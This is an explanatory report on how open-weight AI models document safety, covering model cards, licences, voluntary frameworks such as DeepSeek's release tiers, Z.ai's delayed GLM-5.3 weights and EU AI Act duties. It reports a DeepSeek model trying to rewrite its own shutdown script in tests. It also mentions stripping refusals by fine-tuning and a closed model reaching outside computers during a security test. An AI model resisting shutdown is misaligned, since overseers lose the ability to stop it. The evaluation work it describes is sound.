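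"Verified" can also mean that an organisation submitted its results through its own Hugging Face account. Evaluation Cards, a site that displays test results in a common format, gives such results a checkmark, according to EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark*. A developer that reported "3% harmful responses" could therefore get a checkmark without anyone rerunning the test. EvalEval also notes that developers can close other people's requests to add scores to a model's Hugging Face page, or hide the results. An outsider who found a much higher rate of harmful responses might have to publish it elsewhere.

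### Complaints and removals

Anyone can report a model after upload. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page lists the possible reasons as an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or "other". There is no option for a false or unsupported claim. A report opens a public discussion, which could warn later visitors, but the page doesn't mention any duty for the developer to provide evidence.

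Users seldom discuss safety in these public threads. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, classified 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Access and licensing came up 137 times, compared with four times for bias and content moderation. The researchers excluded models whose discussions were mostly political or non-technical, which may have removed some threads about bias. Even so, user complaints are unlikely to expose many weak safety claims.

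Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* describes the content policy's aim as consent, both to what users see and to how others represent people's identities. The strictest rule concerns child sexual exploitation and terrorism. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use their content to generate such material. The rule does not specify a test or require uploaders to publish what they did. ConductAtlas lists it as a rule for Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

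Outside investigators have found many models that seem to conflict with these aims. The research group AI Forensics examined nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face in 2026, and seven generated fake nude images even though the testers did not try to bypass safeguards, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). The group had to test each model's behaviour directly, and Hugging Face could in principle require such tests before publication. But testing every upload would be expensive for a hub with more than 3 million models, and a test for nudity would miss most other harms.

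Removals after complaints have been uneven. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face took down models that imitated Xi but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. A co-founder justified one removal partly by citing the terms of separate software that the model depended on.

Strict rules on one hub can also lead users to move models to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users copied models to Hugging Face after a rival hub, Civitai, banned those models. When Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* appeared, Hugging Face had not banned the prolific uploaders whose accounts the reporters reviewed. The company said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines.

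Other hosts have similar rules. The Chinese hub OpenCSG recommends a model card, and the template in its *模型卡片* has a section on risks and limitations. OpenCSG asks developers for performance results but only for a description of the risks. On ModelScope, another Chinese hub, nunchaku-tech's header for a compressed image model gives the licence, the original model and the type of modification, but no safety results. This one page doesn't show what ModelScope requires, but its fields for the original model have the same names as Hugging Face's.

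GitHub, which mainly hosts code, bans projects designed for or promoting the creation of child sexual abuse material, terrorist propaganda or non-consensual intimate images. According to GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, the company considers context, including how people configure and market a project. This should work best against projects that advertise a harmful purpose, while a model with an unsupported safety claim would be harder to catch.

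### Permissive licences and forbidden uses

Developers state a model's licence far more often than they document its safety. Erfan and colleagues found a licence for 73% of the models they studied, but under 10% had anything in the safety field. The licences of the 500 most popular models break down as follows, based on counts from Chae and colleagues.

| Terms | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT | 61.4% |
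| Custom licence that includes a use policy, such as Llama's | 17.8% |
| Gemma, which has a separate use policy | 3.4% |
| Other licences (by subtraction) | 2.4% |
| No explicit licence | 15.0% |

The 21.2% of models counted as having a use policy are Gemma and the models with custom licences. Chae and colleagues did not count the Qwen models, another 19.2% of the sample, because neither their model cards nor their licences refer to Alibaba's usage policy. Including them would raise the share to about 40%, so the finding depends heavily on whether to count a policy that people who download the model may never see.

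Chae and colleagues give several reasons why Alibaba might struggle to enforce its policy against someone who downloads a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 and uses it for something the policy forbids.

- A permissive licence is a one-way grant of permission, which takes effect without the user's agreement. A use policy works more like a contract, so the developer would normally have to show that the user had accepted it.
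- US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website only links to, as in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014). A user who never saw the policy has an even better defence.
- Apache 2.0 gives users broad rights and sets out the conditions for redistribution. A separate list of forbidden uses conflicts with those rights, and the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source does not allow a licence to exclude particular fields of use.
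- The developer probably wouldn't find out.

The first two reasons are weaker against a policy that users must accept before downloading than against one that nobody mentions. A developer could therefore improve its position by restricting access and stating its conditions on the request form. But people who download an unrestricted copy uploaded by someone else may never see that form. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user waiting for access to Meta's Llama models was advised to look for such a copy.

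Chae and colleagues base their legal argument mainly on US cases about software and websites, and they acknowledge that rulings vary by country. They also point out that courts have not settled whether copyright covers model weights, since copyright normally requires a human author. If weights aren't covered, a custom licence such as Llama's would also lose much of its force, and the developer would have to rely on contract law. Chae and colleagues' case for adding use policies to licences is therefore weaker than their case that permissive licences and use policies conflict.

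Some newer licences are meant to establish that users have agreed to their terms. Anyone who exercises the rights granted by NUS's *ModelGo Attribution-ResponsibleAI License 2.0 (MG-BY-RAI-2.0)* (2025) agrees to its terms. Chae and colleagues propose revising Apache 2.0 to attach the use policy as an exhibit. Either approach would give a developer a clearer legal claim, but the developer would still have to find out about a violation.

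Even an enforceable use policy is poor evidence that a model is safe. A developer can ban the use of its model for weapons design without having tested whether the model would help with it.

### What happens to a claim when someone modifies the model

When an uploader links a modified model to the original, Hugging Face infers the type of modification, such as fine-tuning, merging or compression, unless the uploader states it. Since May 2026, visitors have been able to hide all modified models from their searches (Hugging Face, 2026). If the uploader provides the link, it shows where the weights came from, but not which safety claims still hold for the modified model.

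Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) observe in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* that cards for modified models often extend the original model's card. Their example is a compressed Llama 2 chat model whose card combines text about the original and the compressed version. They mention this to explain why they excluded modified models from their study, and they did not count how often uploaders repeat, drop or retest a safety claim.

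Chae and colleagues are more concerned that safety information can become detached from a model as people modify and redistribute it. Both problems can occur on the same hub. A repeated claim may be more misleading than lost documentation, because a reader who finds no safety information at least knows that it is missing.

Modifying a model can change its safety as well as its documentation. Chae and colleagues treat it as a basic principle that safety does not automatically carry over to a modified model, though they did not measure how often it is lost. Compression tests by Abbas and colleagues support the principle, since some of the compressed models refused less often. There is also evidence that people can deliberately remove refusals through fine-tuning, but it doesn't establish how much refusal behaviour is lost by accident when someone trains a model on, say, customer-service conversations.

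Hugging Face advises people who upload compressed copies to "document performance differences". It does not specifically ask for safety differences, although a few benchmark runs could reveal both.

Suppose Model A refuses 95% of harmful requests, and a company fine-tunes it for customer service. The new version refuses only 80%, but the company has copied the original model card, so readers still see 95%. Because the company has both sets of weights, it can run the same public benchmark on both and doesn't need the original developer's private prompts. Roughly 40 prompts for each version would be enough to detect a fall of that size, using the usual approximate 95% confidence interval. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% would take a little over 200 for each. Even a small company could run this test, and the result would be much better evidence than the copied figure.

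A merged model has more than one original card, so it is unclear which safety results to copy. If one original model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the other refuses 70%, readers can't predict the merged model's refusal rate from either card.

A developer can sometimes justify relying on an earlier test, as OpenAI did when it reused its gpt-oss study for later content-moderation models. OpenAI gave its reasoning, so readers can assess it and disagree, which they can't do when someone copies a model card without comment.

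### Models trained on another model's outputs

The link to an original model is meant for modified copies of its weights. A developer can also train a model on text that another model wrote, which passes on some of that model's behaviour without copying its weights. Chae and colleagues list several ways to do this:

- generating training examples with the other model
- distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce another model's outputs
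- imitating the other model's preferences
- using the other model to score answers during training

Developers rarely disclose in a standard way which upstream models influenced their own, and Chae and colleagues call the result a "hidden heritage problem". A model may have learned when to refuse from an upstream model with weaknesses of its own. If testers later find a weakness in the upstream model, people who use the newer one won't know to check for it.

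An undisclosed upstream model could also distort a safety score. If the same model generated the training examples and graded the answers, it might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. The training examples it generated may also include test questions. Readers can't check for either problem without knowing which model the developer used.

Licences can be just as hard to trace. DeepSeek's distilled models have an MIT licence but are also subject to the terms of the base models DeepSeek made them from. A person who reads only the MIT licence could miss those terms.

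Disclosure would help testers decide what to look for, but it can't replace a test. The new model may not share the upstream model's weaknesses, and its own training may have introduced others.

### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for open-weight models. It covers the model's origins, its safety training, its observed behaviour, its known weaknesses and the effect of later modifications. It would address several faults in current documentation:

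- Developers would describe the model's behaviour separately for direct requests, paraphrased requests, role-play, requests that escalate over several turns, and jailbreaks.
- They would give the size of the test set and say whether people or a model graded the answers. If they used a model grader, they would name it.
- They would list subjects they had not tested.
- They would report any attempt to remove the safeguards and estimate how much effort it took.
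- People who modify the model could refer to the original card but not copy it word for word. They would have to update the claims and repeat the safety evaluation after significant changes.

The rule on modified models is the most useful part because it makes clear that each claim applies to one release. Chae and colleagues recommend, at minimum, a spot check of the main safety scenarios after any fine-tuning.

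The weakest part of Chae and colleagues' recommendations is that they make benchmark results optional while strongly recommending that developers disclose a model's origins, on the principle of "provenance over benchmarks". A developer could describe those origins in detail without publishing any refusal rates, and readers would still not know how the model behaves. The principle does have some basis, since benchmarks can mislead and a model's origins are hard for an outsider to discover.

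Many of the answers are also checkboxes, such as "Refuses explicit self-harm instructions". A tick doesn't show whether the model refused every time or nine times out of ten. An empty box could mean the model failed or nobody tested it, although some sections include a separate question about whether the developer ran a test. The card also has no field for the grader's error rate or for statistical uncertainty, which readers need to judge a small difference.

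The proposal depends on developers reporting honestly. Chae and colleagues argue that selective reporting becomes harder when the card, the use policy and the licence all have to agree. This seems optimistic, since three documents can agree and still repeat the same unsupported claim. Their other suggestions would do more, particularly outside audits and checks by the hub. They also answer the objection that long disclosures often fail to inform people by arguing that the readers here are technically skilled. That may be true, but developers still have to fill in the card.

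A proposed revision of the Apache licence would replace the copyright notice with a model card. Apache 2.0 requires redistributors to keep a work's notices, so the change could keep safety information from being lost. It could also spread outdated claims, unless people who modify the model follow the safety card's advice to retest it.

### Letting a language model write the card

Hugging Face says it used templates to generate cards for its 200 most-downloaded models, and that every model on the hub from Stanza, a language-analysis toolkit, comes with an automatically generated card. Language models can now write much fuller cards.

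Toma and colleagues built two tools. MCTidy rearranges an existing card under standard headings, and MCGenie writes a new card from the model's files and any associated paper. They tested both on 48 models and compared the results with the original cards.

MCTidy made few mistakes. It left out 4.5% of the individual facts in the median card, and 1.9% of all sections contained misplaced text. It is instructed to add nothing and to write "Not available" where the original card has no information. This is a good rule for safety sections because it makes a missing test visible.

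MCGenie has a harder task, and 54% of its cards were entirely correct. The median card among the rest had one inaccurate section. The errors came mainly from citations that did not match the text and from speculation. On average, the generated cards were about 90% similar in meaning to the originals, but less similar in sections that required judgment, such as caveats and recommendations.

A high similarity score is weak evidence that a safety claim is accurate. "The model refused 97% of harmful requests" and "the model refused 79% of harmful requests" differ only in the number, so a comparison of their general meaning may hardly distinguish them. A single wrong section can also matter a great deal if it is the section on safety.

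The results may also be better than most developers would get. Toma and colleagues chose popular models that came from different organisations and had original cards of at least 1,000 words, and they excluded modified models. MCGenie depended most on having a paper to draw on, which many models on the hub lack. With only 48 cards, the share that were entirely correct could plausibly be from 40% to 67%.

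The main danger is that a generated card will include a plausible safety claim that nobody tested. A language model trained on thousands of model cards can easily write that a model "underwent safety testing", because many cards contain such a sentence. Other software might then copy the claim into an inventory or a modified model's card, and readers who see it in several places could take the repetition as confirmation.

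Developers can avoid this by letting the tool write about safety only from a record of an actual test, with the prompts, answers and grader's verdicts attached. Without a record, it should write "Not available", as MCTidy does.

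## Voluntary safety frameworks and what they ask of open releases

In a safety framework, a company explains which dangerous abilities it will test its most capable models for, and which results would make it delay or cancel a release. The company writes the framework before it decides whether to release a model, whereas a model card describes a release the developer has already decided on. Readers can then compare a safety claim with a standard the company chose before it had the test results.

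Most of the open-weight developers with a framework are American. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published rules for releasing weights, but the document had disappeared from its website by the next day. Z.ai had no published framework for GLM-5.2. It later delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety testing, and outsiders can't tell what the delay achieved.

### What a framework adds to a model card

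A template that METR (2025) wrote for companies shows the usual parts of a safety framework. The company identifies the risks, explains how it will analyse them and decides which are acceptable. It then describes its safeguards, its security measures and its evidence that they work.

A voluntary safety framework differs from a model card because it sets a threshold for release. Suppose a developer promises not to release the weights of any model that, with its refusals removed, beats skilled experts at debugging laboratory protocols. If the experts score 54% and Model B scores 57%, the developer has to withhold the weights or visibly break its promise, whereas without the promise it could report the 57% in a model card and still call the model safe.

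Safety thresholds are often vague or private, so readers can't check how close a model came to the limit. OpenAI, for example, kept the thresholds it used for gpt-oss private.

### The Seoul commitments

Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

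No law enforces these promises. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework, all of them signatories. The other eight signatories had not published one. The table shows the status of some of the main open-weight developers at that time.

| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments | On METR's list in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
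| NVIDIA | Joined later | Yes |
| IBM, Mistral, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No, but published a policy a year later |
| Alibaba, Moonshot AI | No | No |

Thinking Machines Lab, the maker of Inkling, had only announced plans for a threshold by the end of July 2026.

Companies with a safety framework do not necessarily publish more evidence than those without one. A framework is a promise about future decisions, and a company can keep it without showing anyone the results. Meta has a framework and IBM is missing from METR's list, yet IBM scored far higher than Meta on risks in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

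The frameworks also don't set a common rule for open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of how developers and governments handle advanced open-weight models, found large differences in safety practices and no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release such models. The paper recommends tiers of openness based on a risk assessment. DeepSeek's policy is one company's attempt at this.

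### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek had disclosed little about its pre-release safety testing. In September 2025, Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relayed a report that the company had assessed its models for serious risks without publishing the results. That December, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that the company had tested V3.2 for safety before releasing it.

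DeepSeek's 2026 policy is a twelve-page summary covering four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. 程 (2026) gives the fullest account in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, for the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. DeepSeek assesses its online service and its downloadable weights separately, so it could offer a model through its website while keeping the weights private.

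For each of the four risks, DeepSeek places a new model in one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models.

| Tier | Compared with other models on that risk | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A "red-line" analysis, safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
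| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and a red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin |

A model can be in L1 for manipulation and L3 for hacking. Rating each area separately improves on an overall ranking. As ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out, a model that trails on average could still be the most dangerous in one area.

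The five red lines are absolute limits across the four risk areas. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) explains that DeepSeek based them on a framework by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each red line describes a danger by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the abilities that would make the harm possible.

This structure partly addresses the objection to marginal-risk claims that many small increases can add up to a large one. A model that exceeds existing open-weight models is classified as L2 or L3, and DeepSeek must then compare it with a fixed limit as well as with rival models. DeepSeek also commits to recording each model's marginal and cumulative contribution to a risk, along with the risk's severity, likelihood and uncertainty.

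L1 is the weak point because its boundary moves as stronger open-weight models are released. In July 2026, the UK and US institutes found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working attacks. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out on 28 August, scored 54.4% by Z.ai's own count. If DeepSeek had judged hacking by this test alone, a model scoring 40% would have been L2 in mid-August and L1 in September. It would no longer have needed a red-line analysis, even if GLM-5.3 had already crossed the red line. DeepSeek could reasonably reply that withholding the weaker model would protect few people by then, but it would still be releasing that model without checking it against the red line.

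### Testing without filters

For every model it plans to release as open weights, DeepSeek runs tests without the filters used in its online service. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that people who download a model could run it the same way.

Concordia AI had recently shown why this matters. DeepSeek commissioned it to assess the systemic risks of a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the results came out on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. A model card that gave only the 12% would have described the online service accurately and misled anyone downloading the weights. (The evaluator was not entirely detached from the policy, since Concordia AI also helped write the framework behind the red lines.)

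Removing outside filters is a smaller step than removing a model's trained refusals, which OpenAI did in its gpt-oss study. The accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe tests without service-level safeguards, but not tests of retrained copies. If DeepSeek runs only the first kind of test, it will learn how the released model behaves but may underestimate what a determined attacker could make from it.

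DeepSeek says that its evaluations cover what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the safeguards available in each channel reduce the risk enough. Separating ability from tendency is useful for open-weight models because further training can quickly change a model's tendencies.

### What DeepSeek would publish, and what stays inside the company

DeepSeek promises a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report "where appropriate". 程 lists what these will cover at minimum:

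- the model's name, version, release date and provider
- its architecture, size, context length and types of input and output
- how DeepSeek distributes it, and under which licence
- its intended uses and known limits
- its training data, including how DeepSeek handled personal information
- a statement that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, with the risks covered, a summary of the results, the main conclusions and the reasons for releasing it

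The last item is the most valuable because it requires the developer to explain its reasons, which readers can then challenge. DeepSeek says the summary will include results from outside evaluators, but the level of detail could vary widely. DeepSeek could publish scores for each risk with the number of questions and attempts, or state only that the results were within acceptable limits. On the scale that Reuel and colleagues used, the first might score a 3 and the second a 1.

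DeepSeek documents its most important judgment, the safety margin for an L3 model, internally. ChinaTechNews observes that the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish the full analysis. A reader of the model card could therefore learn that a margin existed but not how wide it was.

The ethics committee that approves the release is also made up mostly of insiders. It has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts when it sees a need. DeepSeek also requires its safety evaluators to be independent of the teams that manage releases. This should help somewhat, but both groups work for a company that benefits from releasing the model. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always follow their own rules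 when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

It is unclear whether the policy is in force. 观察者网 found on 4 December that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's transparency page, and worked from copies that other people had saved. Its report gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be correcting the text or reconsidering it. Until the company explains, the policy is better evidence of what DeepSeek was willing to promise when it published the document than of how it will release its next model.

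### The delayed weights of GLM-5.3

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its old name, but The Next Web reports that the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Z.ai did hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 when it announced the model on 14 August 2026. It said the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed two more weeks of testing. Selected security partners got access in the meantime. A researcher at Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to the researcher's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons before.

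Z.ai released the weights on 28 August. It said it had used the extra two weeks for a comprehensive safety evaluation, according to a statement quoted in IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

Z.ai is unusually frank in the model card about what the model can do. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the card has a section on "Emergent Cyber Capability", where Z.ai writes that these skills developed faster than it expected. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, the score rose from 77.2% for GLM-5.2 to 84.5%. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can build attacks, it rose from 29 to 105 with a two-hour limit and from 39 to 130 with six hours. Both models share the same base, so the whole improvement came from later training. "Emergent" may be misleading, since Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise cybersecurity tasks,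 though the size of the gain may still have surprised the company.

Z.ai has explained much less about its safeguards. It told reporters that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights. It may not have made the model very resistant, since Anthropic, a competitor, later got past the model's safeguards in most simulated tests.

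Cornelißen concludes that nobody outside the company can judge what the two weeks accomplished. To settle the question, Z.ai would need to publish results from the same tests on the 14 August and 28 August versions of the model. The delay may also have given security partners time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the model, a benefit that wouldn't show up in the weights. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, over 1,000 of them serious, but this doesn't show how many were fixed during those two weeks.

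The licence adds one safety condition. A company with more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before it can sell access to the model. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The review could catch careless deployment by a large cloud provider, but it does nothing about an attacker running a private copy. The condition also doesn't apply to the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which has an MIT licence.

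Under DeepSeek's tiers, Z.ai might have had to document a safety margin for GLM-5.3, depending on which test it considered more important. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%), which would point to L3 and require a documented margin. On ExploitBench, it trailed both but beat the other open models, which would point to L2, where no documented margin is required. A framework is more useful if the company decides which test matters more before it sees the scores. Z.ai's decision to wait was cautious, but without published criteria, readers can't tell which result would have led it to wait longer or withhold the weights.

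Other Chinese developers may be moving in the same direction. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### Schemes that any developer can join

Several governments and industry groups have set up schemes that don't depend on a company writing its own framework. These schemes differ, but most ask companies to describe their practices rather than report results for a particular model.

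| Scheme | What it asks for | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Answers to a questionnaire | No testing of the models described |
| NIST's documentation work | Nothing; it offers guidance | None |
| Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | Promises to test models and be more transparent | No required outside test |
| US voluntary review, 2026 | Access to models before release | Government review, but apparently not of open weights |

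The Hiroshima framework grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The OECD began collecting reports in February 2025 and publishes them online. In these reports, organisations explain how they identify risks, test and protect their systems, and handle incidents. The reports are useful for comparing procedures, but a developer can describe a thorough testing process without giving a score for any open-weight model, and the OECD does not rerun the tests. If a model card contained the sentence "Model B is safer than Model A", a reader would probably learn from the developer's Hiroshima report who was responsible for testing, but little about whether the sentence was true.

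In 2025, NIST circulated an outline for a standard on documenting AI models and datasets, which it intended to submit to formal standards bodies. A shared format could make omissions easier to spot, as the EvalCard does, but it would not show whether the entries were accurate, since NIST does not inspect developers' model cards.

In December 2024, seventeen companies in China, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to create safety teams, test their models and be more open about what the models can and can't do. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to publish thresholds at which they would withhold a model. A signature is therefore weak evidence about any one release. For example, DeepSeek released V3.2 a year later with no apparent safety tests.

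### The American review and open models

The US scheme could provide the strongest evidence of the four, because the government would examine the model itself. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) explains that an executive order in June called for access to leading models up to 30 days before release. But the public knows little about the reviews. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

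Open models reportedly fall outside the US government's AI risk review. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group of smaller technology companies against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy finds the exemption odd and cites Meta as an example. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached outside computers during a security test because of a mistake by the testing contractor. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, which would apparently exempt a newer and possibly more capable model from review.

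Supporters of the exemption argue that a review would be pointless because anyone can strip the safeguards from open weights. MacCarthy answers that people can sometimes remove them from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning. This understates the difference, because a company can still withdraw access to a model it hosts. A better answer is that reviewers can measure what the model can do without safeguards before the weights are public, when the developer can still decide not to release them. By that reasoning, advance review matters more for open weights than for closed ones.

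Enforcement is harder. MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail, and notes that it could act against hubs and cloud companies. That would reduce ordinary use, but copies would remain abroad and on private machines. CAISI already tests open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 after release, so the US government has some of the technical capacity it would need, but it apparently does not review these models before downloads begin.

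### Who keeps score

Outside groups grade companies on their frameworks and commitments, but "compliance" means something different in each scorecard. METR's list records only whether a company has published a framework. In 2025, SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed from risk management in other dangerous industries, and scores ranged from 8% to 35%. It found that companies generally did not set numerical limits on risk or state the level of ability at which they would pause development. SaferAI's grades cover only what companies wrote, so a company could score well without following its own rules.

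The Future of Life Institute's index covers more of what companies do. For the July 2026 edition, the institute chose indicators and companies, collected evidence and used an independent review panel. A panel can consider things that a checklist misses, such as a weak excuse for a missing test. But the index's grades depend on the panel's judgment and on what companies disclose, so they can't confirm that a company ran an unpublished test properly.

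Stanford CRFM's transparency index is easier to check because its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* prints the company's own statements beside the score for each indicator. On how DeepSeek acquires training data, for example, the report quotes passages about web pages, e-books and licensed data but awards no point. A reader who thinks this is too harsh can see the evidence the graders had. But the index measures disclosure, so DeepSeek could gain points by fully describing a dangerous model.

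None of these scorecards tests whether a company followed its framework for a particular release. If DeepSeek keeps its policy, its next general-purpose model should come with a card that names the four risks, summarises the results and gives the reasons for the decision. Anyone can look for those three things, but checking the safety margin for an L3 model would require access to DeepSeek's internal records.

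## What European Union law requires

Outsiders can't inspect DeepSeek's internal records, but the European Union's AI Act lets officials demand such records from developers. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, can ask for test results, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. For someone reading a model card, the law's main weakness is that it requires safety tests only from developers of the most advanced models. The results go mainly to the AI Office. Developers of smaller models under an open-source licence don't have to document their testing.

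### Which models the law covers

The Act's model rules apply to "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest a rough test, under which a model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, however much computation its training took.

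A common estimate for a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The non-profit Ai2 trained OLMo 2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on about 4 trillion tokens (word fragments). That comes to about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, just over the threshold.

The law also applies to developers outside the EU and to models they give away, but it exempts models developed only for scientific research. The rules cover only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, points out that posting a model on a hub without making money from it may not qualify, so a hobbyist probably has no duties.

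### What developers have to document

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of the basic duties. A developer of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request
- tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
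- publish a summary of the content used for training

Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documentation. *Annex XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the documentation for every model to include its intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, training data and energy consumption. It requires evaluation results only for models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Article 53, however, mentions evaluation results for all models. Given this mismatch, a developer of a model outside that category could plausibly argue that a few capability scores are enough.

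Annex XII lists the minimum information that downstream companies must receive, such as the model's intended tasks and how it works with other software. The list doesn't include safety scores. A company building a customer-service product with a model is entitled to a good understanding of the model's limitations, but not necessarily to be told its refusal rate.

Developers of systemic-risk models have four more duties under Article 55, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. For an open-weight model, protection against theft matters mainly before release, because anyone can download the weights afterward.

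The table compares these documents with the model report, which comes from a voluntary code described below.

| Document | Test methods and results | Outside evaluators | Safeguards | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, ordinary model | Required, but with little detail specified | Not required | Use policy, checks for bias in data | AI Office, on request |
| Technical documentation, systemic-risk model | Detailed description | Described if used | Safety training, where applicable | AI Office, on request |
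| Information for downstream companies | Not on the minimum list | Not required | Use policy | Companies building on the model |
| Training-data summary | None | None | None | Everyone |
| Model report under the code | Detailed, with sample answers | Their reports, or a reason for having none | Detailed | AI Office, with a summary for the public in some cases |

The Act doesn't require a developer to publish evidence for a safety claim. If Google DeepMind gave the AI Office full test results for Gemma 4, it could still write "minimal policy violations" in the model card without a figure. (The Act leaves other EU law on consumer protection in place, so a misleading claim could still cause legal trouble.)

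### The 10²⁵ presumption

The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the level for a general-purpose model. By the formula above, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count in this estimate.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

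The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This matters because computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. OpenAI reported in its model card that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If the chips averaged half that speed, the total was:

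2.1 million × 3,600 seconds × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²⁴

The true figure could be higher if other work, such as generating training examples, counts. But gpt-oss-120b probably falls below the threshold for the presumption, even though an altered copy did better than rival open models on one of OpenAI's biology tests. The AI Act therefore probably didn't require OpenAI's worst-case study.

### How the open-source exemption works

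A developer has to meet four conditions to qualify.

1. The licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model.
2. The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public.
3. The developer doesn't charge for the model or otherwise monetise it.
4. The model doesn't have systemic risk.

A developer that meets all four conditions doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office, inform downstream companies or appoint an EU representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a public training-data summary.

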